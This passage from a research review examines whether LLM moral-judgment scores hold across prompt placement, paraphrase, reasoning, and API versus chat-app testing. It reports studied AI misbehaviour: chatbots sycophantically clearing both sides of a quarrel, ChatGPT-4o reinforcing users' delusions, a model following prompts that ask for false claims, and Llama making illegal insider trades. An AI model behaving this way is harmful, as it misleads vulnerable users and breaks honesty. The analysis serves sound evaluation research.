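Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's system-prompt results suggest that the effect of where the instructions are placed may also depend on the model. Moving them flipped 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, 21% of Qwen's, 19% of DeepSeek's and 11% of Claude's. GPT-4.1 was also the most consistent of the four on repeated runs, so that consistency did not predict how stable its verdicts would be across protocols.

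With 100 posts per model, the percentages are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 30 to 49% for GPT-4.1, 14 to 30% for Qwen, 13 to 28% for DeepSeek and 6 to 19% for Claude. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between GPT-4.1 and Claude, but the order of Qwen, DeepSeek and Claude is uncertain. Claude's 11% may also be mostly noise. Its 6.2% floor for disagreement between repeated runs comes from the full collection, and the rate would probably be higher on a sample with so many contestable posts.

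Claude's apparent steadiness on the 100 originals doesn't fully extend to the rewrites in the larger sample of 1,200 texts. For that sample, van Nuenen and Sachdeva report the average agreement over the three possible pairs of protocols with fixed labels. Claude's verdicts differed in 22.4% of cases on average, and those of the other three models in about 29%. On the originals, Claude's verdicts changed in 13% of cases when it explained first and in 11% when the instructions moved. Its verdicts under those two protocols can therefore have differed from each other in at most 24% of cases, so its average over the three pairs can't have exceeded 16%.

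It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from placement. The paper describes the instructions as identical in both positions, but the versions printed in its appendices differ. The user-message version explains at some length the verdict that no one is to blame, adding that "Nobody needs to be held accountable", while the system-prompt version defines it in one line. A model that is sensitive to how a label is defined would have flipped some verdicts even if the instructions had stayed in the same place. The paper also doesn't give the direction of these flips for each model, so the results can't show whether moving the instructions would have changed a ranking.

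Two studies of other tasks support the idea that the placement of instructions affects models unequally. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays while following up to 160 rules, and put the same block of rules in either the system prompt or the user's message. With 160 rules, putting them in the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.1 for Qwen 35B. It lowered compliance by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and its rules have nothing to do with morality. But the rules were identical in both positions, so their wording can't explain the result.

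Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, found instead that models shifted in the same direction. They told six commercial models which demographic group the user belonged to, again in one of the two positions, and asked for descriptions of various groups. All six models gave more biased descriptions when the information was in the system prompt, and the effect was greater in larger models. A shift like this could still change a ranking, because its size varied between models.

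### Whether longer reasoning helps

A model's answers might depend less on how the tester asks if the model works through the dilemma first. To test this, van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the 1,200 texts to four reasoning models: o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. They used only the three protocols with fixed labels. The flip rate was 19.4% overall, and rates for individual models ranged from 17.2% for o3-mini to 22.9% for QwQ-32B.

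This looks slightly better than the standard models' 22 to 28%, but those figures come from the 100 originals alone. Two pairs of models allow a fairer comparison because the reasoning and standard versions share the same base. With extended thinking, Claude gave the same verdict under all three protocols for 69.2% of texts, compared with 67.8% without it. DeepSeek did so for 61.3% (R1) and 58.6% (V3). Reasoning therefore made little difference in either pair. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 78.4%, far above GPT-4.1's 58.9%, but these are different models, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

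In the intermediate text that three of the models produced, a model sometimes re-checked its conclusion, for instance by considering the other party's side. Where this happened under all three protocols, the verdicts agreed only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% where it never happened. Re-checking probably didn't cause the disagreement, because when one model re-checked a post, the others usually did too. This suggests that closely balanced dilemmas prompt more re-checking and that their verdicts are also the easiest to change.

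### Free-form advice

The largest change came from removing the instructions. Under the original protocol, 38.2% of verdicts blamed the narrator alone. When the models received only the post and could reply in any form, the figure fell to 9.2%. The replies tended to reassure the narrator and offer practical suggestions, and 21.0% of replies to the unaltered posts contained no verdict. Missing verdicts can't account for the whole drop. Even if every reply without a verdict were counted as blaming the narrator alone, the total would be about 30%, which is 8 points below the figure under the original protocol.

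The exact flip rate of 55% is much less certain, because another model, GPT-4.1-mini, had to decide which verdict each piece of advice implied. On 59 validation replies, two human raters chose the same verdict 67.8% of the time, while GPT-4.1-mini matched one of them on 47.5% of replies and the other on 55.9%. The researchers deliberately included a high share of ambiguous replies in this set, so GPT-4.1-mini was probably more accurate overall. Still, when it misread a reply, a model that had kept its opinion could appear to have changed it.

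The paper also names two different coders, GPT-4.1-mini in its methods section and Gemini in its tables. If Gemini produced the published results, the validation applies to the wrong model.

The direction of the shift, towards clearing the narrator, is better established than its size. Human raters agreed 88.7% of the time when they only had to decide whether a reply put any blame on the narrator. On this coarser measure, 775 verdicts moved from blaming to clearing the narrator when the models gave free-form advice, and 100 moved the other way. The sample had a larger share of verdicts against the narrator than the full collection, so more verdicts could move towards clearing, but this is hardly enough to explain a ratio of nearly eight to one.

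### A different question may deserve a different answer

A defender of transfer can reply that many of these flips aren't inconsistencies. A juror has to decide who was at fault, while a friend of the accused may talk about what to do next, and the same person could do both without changing their mind. On this view, free-form advice and a forced verdict are different tasks, so nobody should expect the same score on both.

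*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) also separates two questions, by presenting each scenario to a model twice with the same facts and options, once as something it has to act on ("You are Dana, the release coordinator") and once as a story about Dana for it to judge. In one scenario, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that Dana should make the honest entry in a record, but when it played Dana it chose a different entry in 20 of 32 runs. Averaging the two results would hide the difference between the model's judgment and its choices.

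A model's choices also depend on which options the test offers. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added a compromise and a reframed solution to two-option dilemmas and found that the choices of 15 models changed substantially. A model can prefer A to B and, without contradiction, prefer a compromise to both. Closed-weight models, whose parameters are not public, generally preferred the compromise, while open-weight models varied. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses two-option questions and acknowledges that they leave out compromises and requests for clarification.

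The reply also has some force for the point-of-view results. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that a retelling can subtly change how much agency or intent a character seems to have, and both can be morally relevant. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cites research in which people's moral judgments also changed with the order of the scenarios and the wording of the question, and describes it as unsettled whether these effects are larger in language models.

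But even if a model has a good reason to answer differently when the task changes, its score on one task doesn't carry over to the other. If free-form advice is a separate task, a forced-choice score won't show how chatbots advise people, so a researcher who wants to know that has to test advice. The reply is also weak when only the placement of the instructions changes. A model that receives the same question, story and labels has no new reason to change its verdict because part of the text is in the system prompt. To defend a ranking against that change, a tester would have to run the models both ways and show that their scores shift by similar amounts.

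## The case for testing the chatbot people use, not the model behind it

When someone asks ChatGPT whether to report a colleague, both the model and the rest of the platform shape the answer. A researcher who wants to know what answers people get can put the dilemma to the app. For this purpose, an API score is a proxy whose value depends on how well it predicts the app's answers.

On this view, a system prompt is part of the product being tested, so a careful tester should keep it. If a provider's instructions make a chatbot's moral ratings milder, a test without those instructions will produce harsher ratings than the chatbot's users see.

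Wang and colleagues treat this as a question of ecological validity, which is how well performance on a test predicts behaviour in ordinary use. They divide it into content, task and context. Testing the app improves only the context. A trolley problem typed into ChatGPT still has unusual content, because few users ask about trolleys. Choosing yes or no is also a different task from giving advice.

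### An audit of seven chatbots

Wang and colleagues tested two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini on nine benchmarks to find out how well API scores predict chat scores. For the six benchmarks that measure general abilities, such as science knowledge and arithmetic, they used a shortened set of 858 questions. The other three consisted of 200 questions on social bias, 200 on specialist facts, and 100 pairs of posts based on "Am I the Asshole" (AITA), the forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used.

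The researchers opened new paid accounts with each provider and ran every question five times in the browser and five times through the API. Their software waited until all the sessions were ready, then submitted the same text to all of them within seconds. This reduced the risk that a model update would reach the browser or the API first.

According to the paper's main text, every question got a new chat, but according to an appendix, the 200 bias questions ran one after another in a single session, so later questions came with a conversation history. When the researchers reran that benchmark with a separate chat for each question, the scores hardly changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 83.1% instead of 84.0%, and GPT 5.3 Instant scored 93.7% instead of 93.9%. They didn't run this check on the AITA posts, where an earlier verdict in the same chat might matter more.

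API scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher than chat scores (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven systems did worse in the chat interface, by 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) to 4.6 points (GPT 5.4 Thinking). Answers were also less repeatable in the chat interface, where two runs on the same question gave the same result 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API.

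The AITA posts account for much of the difference between API and app scores. Their average gap was 11.9 points, more than twice that of any other benchmark. Without them, the average gap across benchmarks falls from about 3.5 points to 2.4. API results were therefore a fairly good guide to how the apps handled science questions, but were much less reliable for their judgments of personal conflicts.

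### The result closest to a moral test

Each AITA pair consists of a post whose narrator the forum cleared and a version told from the opposite perspective, whose narrator is in the wrong. As in Klem and Peters's paired test, clearing both narrators counts as sycophantic. The score is the percentage of pairs on which a chatbot doesn't clear both, so a higher score means less sycophancy.

| System | API | Chat interface | API rank | Chat rank |
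|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 86.6 | 78.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8 | 66.8 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 84.8 | 75.6 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2 | 68.1 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 66.2 | 5 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.6 | 44.2 | 6 | 7 |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 67.6 | 70.6 | 7 | 3 |

Six of the seven systems cleared both narrators more often in the chat interface. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 27.4% of pairs through the API and 55.8% in the app. Random variation can't explain that gap, because two runs of Haiku on the same pair agreed 96% of the time through the API and 91% in the app. The exception was GPT 5.3 Instant, whose score was 3 points higher in the app, a difference that could be due to chance.

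The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.5. The squared rank differences add up to 28, which gives 1 − (6 × 28)/(7 × 48). Gemini 3 Flash Fast, which drops from second to fifth, and GPT 5.3 Instant, which climbs from last to third, account for 25 of the 28. The other five systems keep the same order among themselves, so a test that left out those two would have found identical rankings.

Across the nine benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.52, ranging from 0.07 to 0.96. The lowest came from a set of arithmetic problems on which all seven API scores were between 97.9% and 99.1%, so tiny differences could change the ranking. Near-ties explain the AITA ranking less well, since Gemini 3 Flash Fast fell by 19 points.

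The AITA score is a limited moral measure. A chatbot that blamed every narrator would score 100, so a low score could reflect general leniency or a tendency to please the user. Unlike a moral foundations profile, the score also doesn't show which considerations a chatbot weighs.

The result for ChatGPT also conflicts with that of Klem and Peters, who found ChatGPT-5.3 much more likely to clear both parties in the chat interface. Wang and colleagues found a slightly lower rate in that interface for what appears to be the same product. Differences in the posts, wording, date or subscription could all contribute. The ChatGPT accounts in the audit were on the Enterprise plan, and a provider may use different instructions or model variants for other customers, so even a score from the real app may not hold for all its users.

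### Attempts to copy the chat interface

If testers could make an API behave like the app, they could keep the convenience of the API and still measure what users see. Wang and colleagues tried this by adding publicly circulated copies of the providers' system prompts to their API requests. They had copies for five of the seven systems. The AITA scores were as follows:

| System | API alone | API with circulated prompt | Chat interface |
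|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 67.6 | 56.5 | 70.6 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 84.8 | 73.4 | 75.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2 | 88.0 | 68.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 66.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8 | 55.9 | 66.8 |

The method worked only for GPT 5.4 Thinking, where the remaining gap of 2.2 points could be due to chance. The prompt moved Claude Opus 4.6 away from its chat score and barely affected Claude Sonnet 4.6. It moved Gemini 3 Flash Fast from 19 points above its chat score to 11 points below. The average size of the five gaps was 10.6 points without the prompts and 11.3 with them.

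The paper reports that the average absolute gap across all nine benchmarks went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The gaps in its appendix average 3.8 points before and 4.2 after, so the researchers may have averaged over individual questions rather than over benchmarks. Neither calculation shows a meaningful improvement.

The system prompts did make the API less consistent, lowering agreement between runs from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the chat interfaces' 94.8%. A system prompt may therefore explain some of the chat interfaces' inconsistency, although two systems can be equally inconsistent and still give different answers.

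A second set of tests varied the sampling and reasoning settings of GPT 5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The sampling tests used temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.7, and top-p values of 0.9 and 0.95. Top-p restricts sampling to the most probable words whose probabilities add up to the chosen value. Neither setting had a significant effect on accuracy, which varied by at most 1.6 points. Changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in one of eight cases, where GPT 5.4's accuracy at completing everyday scenarios varied by 2.2 points.

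These settings might matter more for moral verdicts. The researchers tested them only on the social bias questions and the everyday scenarios, which have correct answers that the models usually found. A verdict on a closely balanced quarrel is easier to change. The researchers also ran each setting only three times, so they could have missed small effects.

### What the failed copies leave open

These controls failed, which is good evidence that outside testers can't yet reproduce chat scores by adjusting an API in these ways, but much weaker evidence about what causes the gap. The researchers had to guess which API model matched each app, so the app and the API may have been running different versions (checkpoints) of a model.

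A different checkpoint could easily produce gaps of this size. When Wang and colleagues compared two versions through the API, GPT 5.3 Instant scored 67.6 on AITA and GPT 5.4 with reasoning turned off scored 82.0. This 14.4-point difference is larger than the gap between API and app for five of the seven systems. If a provider's app ran a variant that differed from the API model as much as these two versions do, that alone would be enough to explain most of the results.

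The failure to reproduce the app's results doesn't rule out the system prompt as the cause, either. With the circulated prompt, GPT 5.3 Instant's accuracy on the everyday scenarios dropped from 88.3% to 63.0%, yet the app scored 91.3%. If the app used that text with the same model, something else in the app must have offset the 25-point loss. The circulated copy is at least as likely to have been wrong or out of date. The researchers also varied one setting at a time, so they could have missed a combination that works, such as the correct prompt with a particular level of reasoning.

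The study could rule out some explanations with more confidence than others. Both interfaces received the same plain text, with memory and tools switched off where possible. Accuracy on the bias questions didn't differ significantly between accounts with the same provider, and the time of day made almost no difference. The remaining possible explanations are the model version, the provider's instructions, hidden routing, the servers that run the model and filters on the output.

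The cause of the gap between the app and the API is less important for knowing what users see. Whether it comes from the prompt or the checkpoint, the API score for Claude Haiku 4.5 would mislead someone who wants to know how the app judges quarrels. The cause matters to anyone who wants to attribute the app's leniency to the model or find out which change would remove it.

### Delusions and sensitive statements

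Two other audits compared chat interfaces with APIs. Both measured behaviour that depends more on judgment than on knowledge, though neither used moral dilemma scores.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, both since superseded, in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user drawn to conspiracy theories or showing signs of mania. Two research assistants graded every reply for four negative behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four positive ones, such as pushing back or suggesting professional help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total per turn.

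| | ChatGPT-4o, API | ChatGPT-4o, chat | ChatGPT-5, API | ChatGPT-5, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Positive behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

ChatGPT-4o behaved worse through the API than in the app, while ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API. The evidence is stronger for ChatGPT-4o. For ChatGPT-5, the difference in negative behaviours is 0.31, well within the standard error of about 0.8. The difference in positive behaviours is 1.83 with a standard error of about 1.0, which is suggestive at best with 14 conversations per condition.

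The API and app results both support the conclusion that ChatGPT-5 was the safer of the two versions, but testing only the API would overstate the improvement users experienced. Negative behaviours fell by 10.8 points between the versions through the API, about twice the 5.1-point drop in the app.

These differences appeared even though OpenAI offered the API versions as close matches for the app. According to OpenAI documentation quoted by Kirgis and colleagues, the name gpt-5-chat-latest "points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT". The researchers list several things that could still differ between the app and the API, including further training, instructions, filters and a router that sends sensitive conversations to another model. The date of testing also matters, because tests using the same API name had produced almost opposite results two months earlier.

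*Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compares content moderation in Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 when each is used through the API and through the web interface. In October 2025, the researchers submitted 100 statements and questions about religion, politics, sexuality, hate speech and other sensitive subjects to both models each way. Evaluators then decided which answer in each pair was more heavily moderated, for example because it withheld information or added warnings. The researchers conclude that the web interfaces were more restrictive.

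| Evaluator | Gemini: web more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: web more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |

The abstract presents GPT-4o's figures as the rates at which answers were moderated, but they are the shares of pairs in which one answer was *more* moderated than the other. All three evaluators found a difference in the same direction, but the evidence is weaker than this agreement suggests. The human annotators saw a difference in only 10 pairs for Gemini and 4 for ChatGPT. If web and API were equally restrictive, a gap at least as large as GPT-4o's 18 to 9 split would still occur about one time in eight. Only Claude's judgments show a difference too large to attribute to chance, and they matched the human annotators'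 judgments of ChatGPT's answers in just 14% of cases.

A fourth evaluator, a classifier that judged each answer separately, found more moderation in Gemini's API answers (89%) than in its web answers (78%), although it strongly agreed with the others about ChatGPT. The test protocol also differed between platforms, because Lipphardt and colleagues put a short instruction in the system prompt for the API but in the user's message for the web interface. The placement of an instruction can itself affect answers.

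The clearest result is that ChatGPT's web answers were almost twice as long as its API answers, while Gemini's web answers were about a quarter shorter. Length could affect a moral test that asks for free-form advice, because a longer answer has more room for qualifications that a coder might read as "everyone is at fault".

### Published and hidden system prompts

Testers could copy a chat interface more accurately if they had the provider's actual instructions. Anthropic publishes prompts for its Claude apps, including earlier versions, and states that updates to them don't apply to the API. But according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the text for current models is only one version of the core prompt, which the company uses in some chats with web search turned off.

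In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations, which the published prompt no longer mentions. Its reply gave the rules for using the tool and attributed them to a separate block of instructions, one of several that the app adds for features such as memory, search and file creation. A chatbot's account of its own instructions isn't proof, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it publishes a single version of the core prompt.

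Unofficial copies also circulate. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) uses one from an online collection of leaked prompts. Such a copy might include text that the provider left out of the official version, but outsiders can't reliably confirm that it is complete.

The published prompts would allow at least one better experiment. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest AITA gap in the audit, 28.4 points, but the researchers left it out of the system-prompt test because they treated it as having no public prompt. Willison notes that Anthropic's documentation does include one, with versions dated October 2025 and January 2026. Running the AITA pairs through the API with the January version would show whether the core prompt accounts for any of that gap.

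Several passages in Anthropic's prompts concern contested questions. In a separate post, Willison quotes an instruction in the Claude Opus 5 prompt to treat US export controls "like any other current political topic", which means giving a fair account instead of personal opinions. According to the summary in daily.dev's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 added protection against users who demand a yes or no on a contested topic so they can share a screenshot of the reply.

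The yes-or-no instruction could directly affect moral dilemma tasks, many of which force a choice between two answers. Suppose a tester asks whether a doctor should help a terminally ill patient to die and allows only "yes" or "no". The model may pick one through the API, where the instruction is absent by default, but explain both sides and pick neither in the app. The instruction might not apply to the trolley problem, because it isn't a current controversy. If so, the system prompt would change the answers to some test items but not others.

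Style instructions could matter too. Fable 5.1's prompt asks for brief answers with few caveats, which might make its advice look more decisive than it would without the prompt. Models also differ in how readily they follow such instructions. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is more likely than recent Claude models to follow some system prompts that ask for false claims.

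Fable and Mythos are an unusually clear case of one model behind different platforms. The Fable 5.1 prompt, dated 1 September 2026, states that both "share the same underlying model", and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), the Korean edition of the documentation page, confirms this. Fable is generally available and has additional safety measures for dual-use capabilities, which can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Mythos lacks those measures and is open only to approved organisations.

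This is Anthropic's own description, and outsiders can't inspect the models to verify it. If it is correct, a difference between the moral scores of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 under the same prompt and settings would suggest that the safeguards caused it, not the underlying model. The safeguards could well affect answers to a dilemma about whether to help someone break into a computer system to prevent a greater harm, but they may have no effect on one about a wedding or a lost wallet.

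### The reply in favour of the API

Researchers who prefer the API can accept all of this and reply that they are asking a different question. Someone who wants to know whether training made one model more concerned with loyalty than another has good reason to remove the providers' chat instructions. Kirgis and colleagues, who argue for testing the chat interface, acknowledge that the API helps isolate a model's behaviour from noise the interface may introduce.

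API tests can also be much larger. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 chat queries every three hours, or 1,200 a day. At that rate, collecting the roughly 41,000 judgments per model that van Nuenen and Sachdeva gathered would take over a month of continuous testing for each model. Terms of service may prohibit automated use of an app, and Lipphardt and colleagues had to enter their prompts by hand after the websites blocked their software. A chat test with a small sample may miss a difference that an API test would find easily.

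The strongest argument for using the API is that other researchers can repeat the test. If a paper names a snapshot and gives its prompts and settings, another group can run the same requests as long as the provider keeps that snapshot available. Nobody can rerun a test on the ChatGPT app as it was in May 2026. The auditors saved the full web page for every chat answer, which would let others check the scoring but not collect new answers under the same conditions.

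A repeatable API score can still be a poor proxy for how the app behaves. Claude Haiku 4.5's AITA results were highly repeatable through the API but differed from its results in the app by 28 points. The API's default state is also artificial, because developers who build products on it often add a system prompt. A test without one measures neither the provider's app nor those developers' products.

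Chat tests also only approximate what users see. The audits used new or temporary chats and mostly paid subscriptions, while many people use free accounts or have months of saved conversations. Researchers therefore have to choose which users to study, and an account with no history may represent few of them.

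## Whether a stable preference lies beneath changes of wording

Suppose a model diverts the trolley in 70% of runs under one wording and in 30% under another with the same meaning. One explanation is that the model has a stable preference about such cases, and each wording measures it with some error. Another is that the wording partly forms the answer, so the model has a separate tendency for each wording and no underlying preference to measure.

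On the measurement-error view, a score is the model's preference plus an error that comes from the wording. If the errors are independent and centre on zero, averaging over many wordings removes most of the error and leaves the preference. Two platforms that require different wordings could then still give comparable results. On the constitutive view, the same average describes only the wordings in the test, and other wordings might give a different average.

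### A preference that reversed with the labels

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated Takemoto's Moral Machine study with Llama 2 7B and 50,000 scenarios. They got nearly the same preferences as Takemoto, but when they changed the labels of the two outcomes from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", almost every preference reversed.

With the new labels, the model chose (B) in nearly all its valid answers. Always choosing (B) should produce AMCEs of about zero, because each attribute should appear equally often under either label. Oh and Demberg therefore checked the scenarios and found that they were unbalanced. Where group size varied, Case 1 spared the larger group in 6,256 of 8,342 scenarios, or 75%. A model with no preference about numbers that always picked the first option would therefore spare the larger group 75% of the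 time and the smaller group 25%, for an AMCE of +0.50, or −0.50 if it always picked the second.

Oh and Demberg rebuilt the dataset so that each attribute was equally likely to appear in either option. They then gave four open-weight models each scenario in 16 forms. Some forms swapped the labels or the order of the outcomes, some changed the separators between sections, and one asked which case was better "for you" instead of for autonomous driving. Excluding invalid replies, Llama 3 8B gave the same answer in all 16 forms for 1.28% of scenarios, and Llama 3.1 70B did so for 12.61%.

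These figures exaggerate the instability, because a single change among 16 answers counts as a failure. On average, a new form changed about a fifth of the 70B model's answers. If those changes had occurred at random, fewer than 4% of scenarios would have kept the same answer throughout. Since 12.61% did, the model's answers must have been more stable on some scenarios than on others.

In a further test, Oh and Demberg picked out scenarios that differed in only one attribute and compared three answers to each: the original, one from a changed prompt, and one from the same change with (A)/(B) labels. A model choosing at random would give inconsistent answers, meaning that the three did not all match, 75% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B gave inconsistent answers in 70% of the scenarios about men and women, which is close to guessing, but in only 22% of those about numbers of lives and 16% of those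 about humans and pets. It therefore seems to have had a preference on some questions and little or none on others.

Confusing instructions don't fully explain the instability either. When one outcome killed the pedestrians and the other spared everyone, the 70B model spared them in 99% of cases with the original labels and 94% with the letters. But it answered correctly in every form for only 64.5% of these easy scenarios, so the format caused some errors even without a dilemma.

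### Five paraphrases of the same decision

Newer and larger models can still change their verdicts when the wording changes. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested nine of them as agents that had to take or decline an action instead of answering a question. In one scenario, an agent monitoring a chemical plant can stop a leak, but it has instructions to wait for legal review. In another, a support agent can sell an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a financial company's agent can answer a question about personal data directly or just link to the privacy policy.

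Each scenario had five levels of stakes, such as a higher price for the upgrade, and five paraphrases that kept every number and morally relevant fact. The researchers ran each combination 100 times at a temperature of 0.7. In a separate test, temperature also affected some models' verdicts. The spread is the difference between the highest and lowest action rates among the paraphrases at one level of stakes. The table gives each model's largest spread and its "competence" in each scenario, on a scale from 0 to 1.

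| Model | Worst spread (points) | Chemical leak | Data question | Upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| GLM 5.1 | 86 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 | 73 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 55 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
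| Mistral Large 2512 | 46 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 |

Random variation can't account for these spreads. If a model acted half the time regardless of wording, five samples of 100 runs each would typically span about 12 points, and the widest of 15 such groups would span about 20. But each figure is the widest spread among 15 groups, so it shows how far a single paraphrase can mislead a tester rather than the typical difference between paraphrases.

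Competence combines four measures: stability across paraphrases, whether the action rate moves in one direction as the stakes rise, whether it stays away from 50%, and whether the model takes the better option once everyone involved wants and permits it. The same model can do well in one scenario and badly in another, as Gemini did with scores of 0.99 and 0.21.

To see how the stability measure works, suppose that a model acts in 10%, 20%, 90%, 95% and 85% of runs under the five paraphrases at one level of stakes:

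1. The mean rate is 0.60. The squared distances from it add up to 0.685, and dividing by 4 gives a variance of 0.171.
2. With 100 runs per paraphrase, sampling noise would contribute about 0.60 × 0.40/100, or 0.0024. Subtracting it leaves 0.169.
3. The largest possible variance for five rates is 0.30, which occurs when two are 0 and three are 1. Dividing by it gives 0.563.
4. The square root of 0.563 is 0.75, and 1 − 0.75 gives a stability of 0.25.

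To score a whole scenario, Libert and colleagues average the result of the third step over the five levels and then take the root. If the paraphrases agreed perfectly at the other four levels, the model's stability would be 0.66. A model can therefore get a moderate score even when the wording nearly decides the verdict at one level.

The measure of whether a model stays away from 50% has a similar problem, because it uses the average over paraphrases. In the example above, the score would be 1 − 4 × 0.60 × 0.40, or 0.04, which suggests that the model chooses almost at random. Yet under each paraphrase the model makes the same choice in at least 80% of runs. Libert and colleagues report that six of the nine models scored below 0.20 on this measure in the data scenario, and conclude that the same prompt led to opposite verdicts about half the time. But models that gave opposite verdicts on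 different paraphrases could also score this low.

### Two explanations and their remedies

Libert and colleagues accept that their results fit two explanations. The model may have an underlying policy that surface features obscure, because of competing training objectives, poor generalisation or limited moral reasoning. Or it may have no policy beyond its inconsistent verdicts, because a model predicts each word from the exact text before it, so the wording helps produce the verdict.

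They argue that the remedy depends on which explanation is right. If a policy exists, developers can train the model to give the same verdict across paraphrases. If no policy exists, training on outputs is "insufficient in principle", and developers can only restrict the settings in which the model acts. This last step is doubtful because training might teach a model to treat paraphrases alike even if it had no consistent policy beforehand. A successful remedy therefore wouldn't show which explanation was right.

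Stable verdicts aren't enough to show that a model has a stable preference. Libert and colleagues reworded a published scenario in which a trading agent can use inside information. Llama 3.3 70B's rate of illegal trades ranged from 0% to 88.7% across the variants, and changing the company's name alone had a significant effect. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never made the illegal trade in 27,000 reworded trials. They may have a firm disposition against insider trading, or their training may have taught them to recognise this well-known scenario.

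### Whether models rank moral values

A tester can also check whether a model's preferences are consistent without paraphrasing the dilemmas. If a model judges cruelty worse than disloyalty and disloyalty worse than disrespect, it should judge cruelty worse than disrespect. This property is called transitivity, and without it no ranking can represent the model's choices.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* tests for a stable preference among seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. The researchers showed each model two violations at a time, taken from Clifford and colleagues' vignettes, and asked which was morally worse. The seven principles make 21 pairs, and each model judged every pair at six levels of severity and in two presentation orders. This produced 12 sets of 21 choices per model, or 60 sets for the five models.

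The tests ran from January to April 2026. The researchers read the probability that each model gave to "1" and "2" as the first token of its reply, instead of collecting repeated answers. This avoids sampling noise, but it excludes models whose probabilities aren't available, such as Claude, and leaves no room for reasoning before the answer.

The researchers checked each set against three standards. The weakest requires one ranking to match the model's more probable choice in every pair. The strict version also requires the model to make that choice with at least 90% probability. The third allows a mixture of rankings, as if the model drew one at random for each answer.

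| Model | One ranking | One ranking at 90% | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Total | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

The total of 36 is far above chance, since only 5,040 (0.24%) of the 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, ways to decide 21 pairs fit a ranking. The models' choices therefore showed considerable order, though it was usually weak. Some of that order may reflect how serious the acts were, since human raters had judged the physical-care violation worse than the loyalty violation at every level.

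Some failures look systematic. At the second level of severity, the judgments of both GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek formed a cycle among the same three acts, regardless of which act in a pair came first. The acts were a staff member talking over the mayor's speech, a boy telling a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general saying that he would never buy an American product. Presentation order alone would be unlikely to produce this repeated cycle.

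Reversing the presentation order changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. That count includes even cases where only two neighbouring principles swapped places, as happened with GPT-5.2 at the mildest level.

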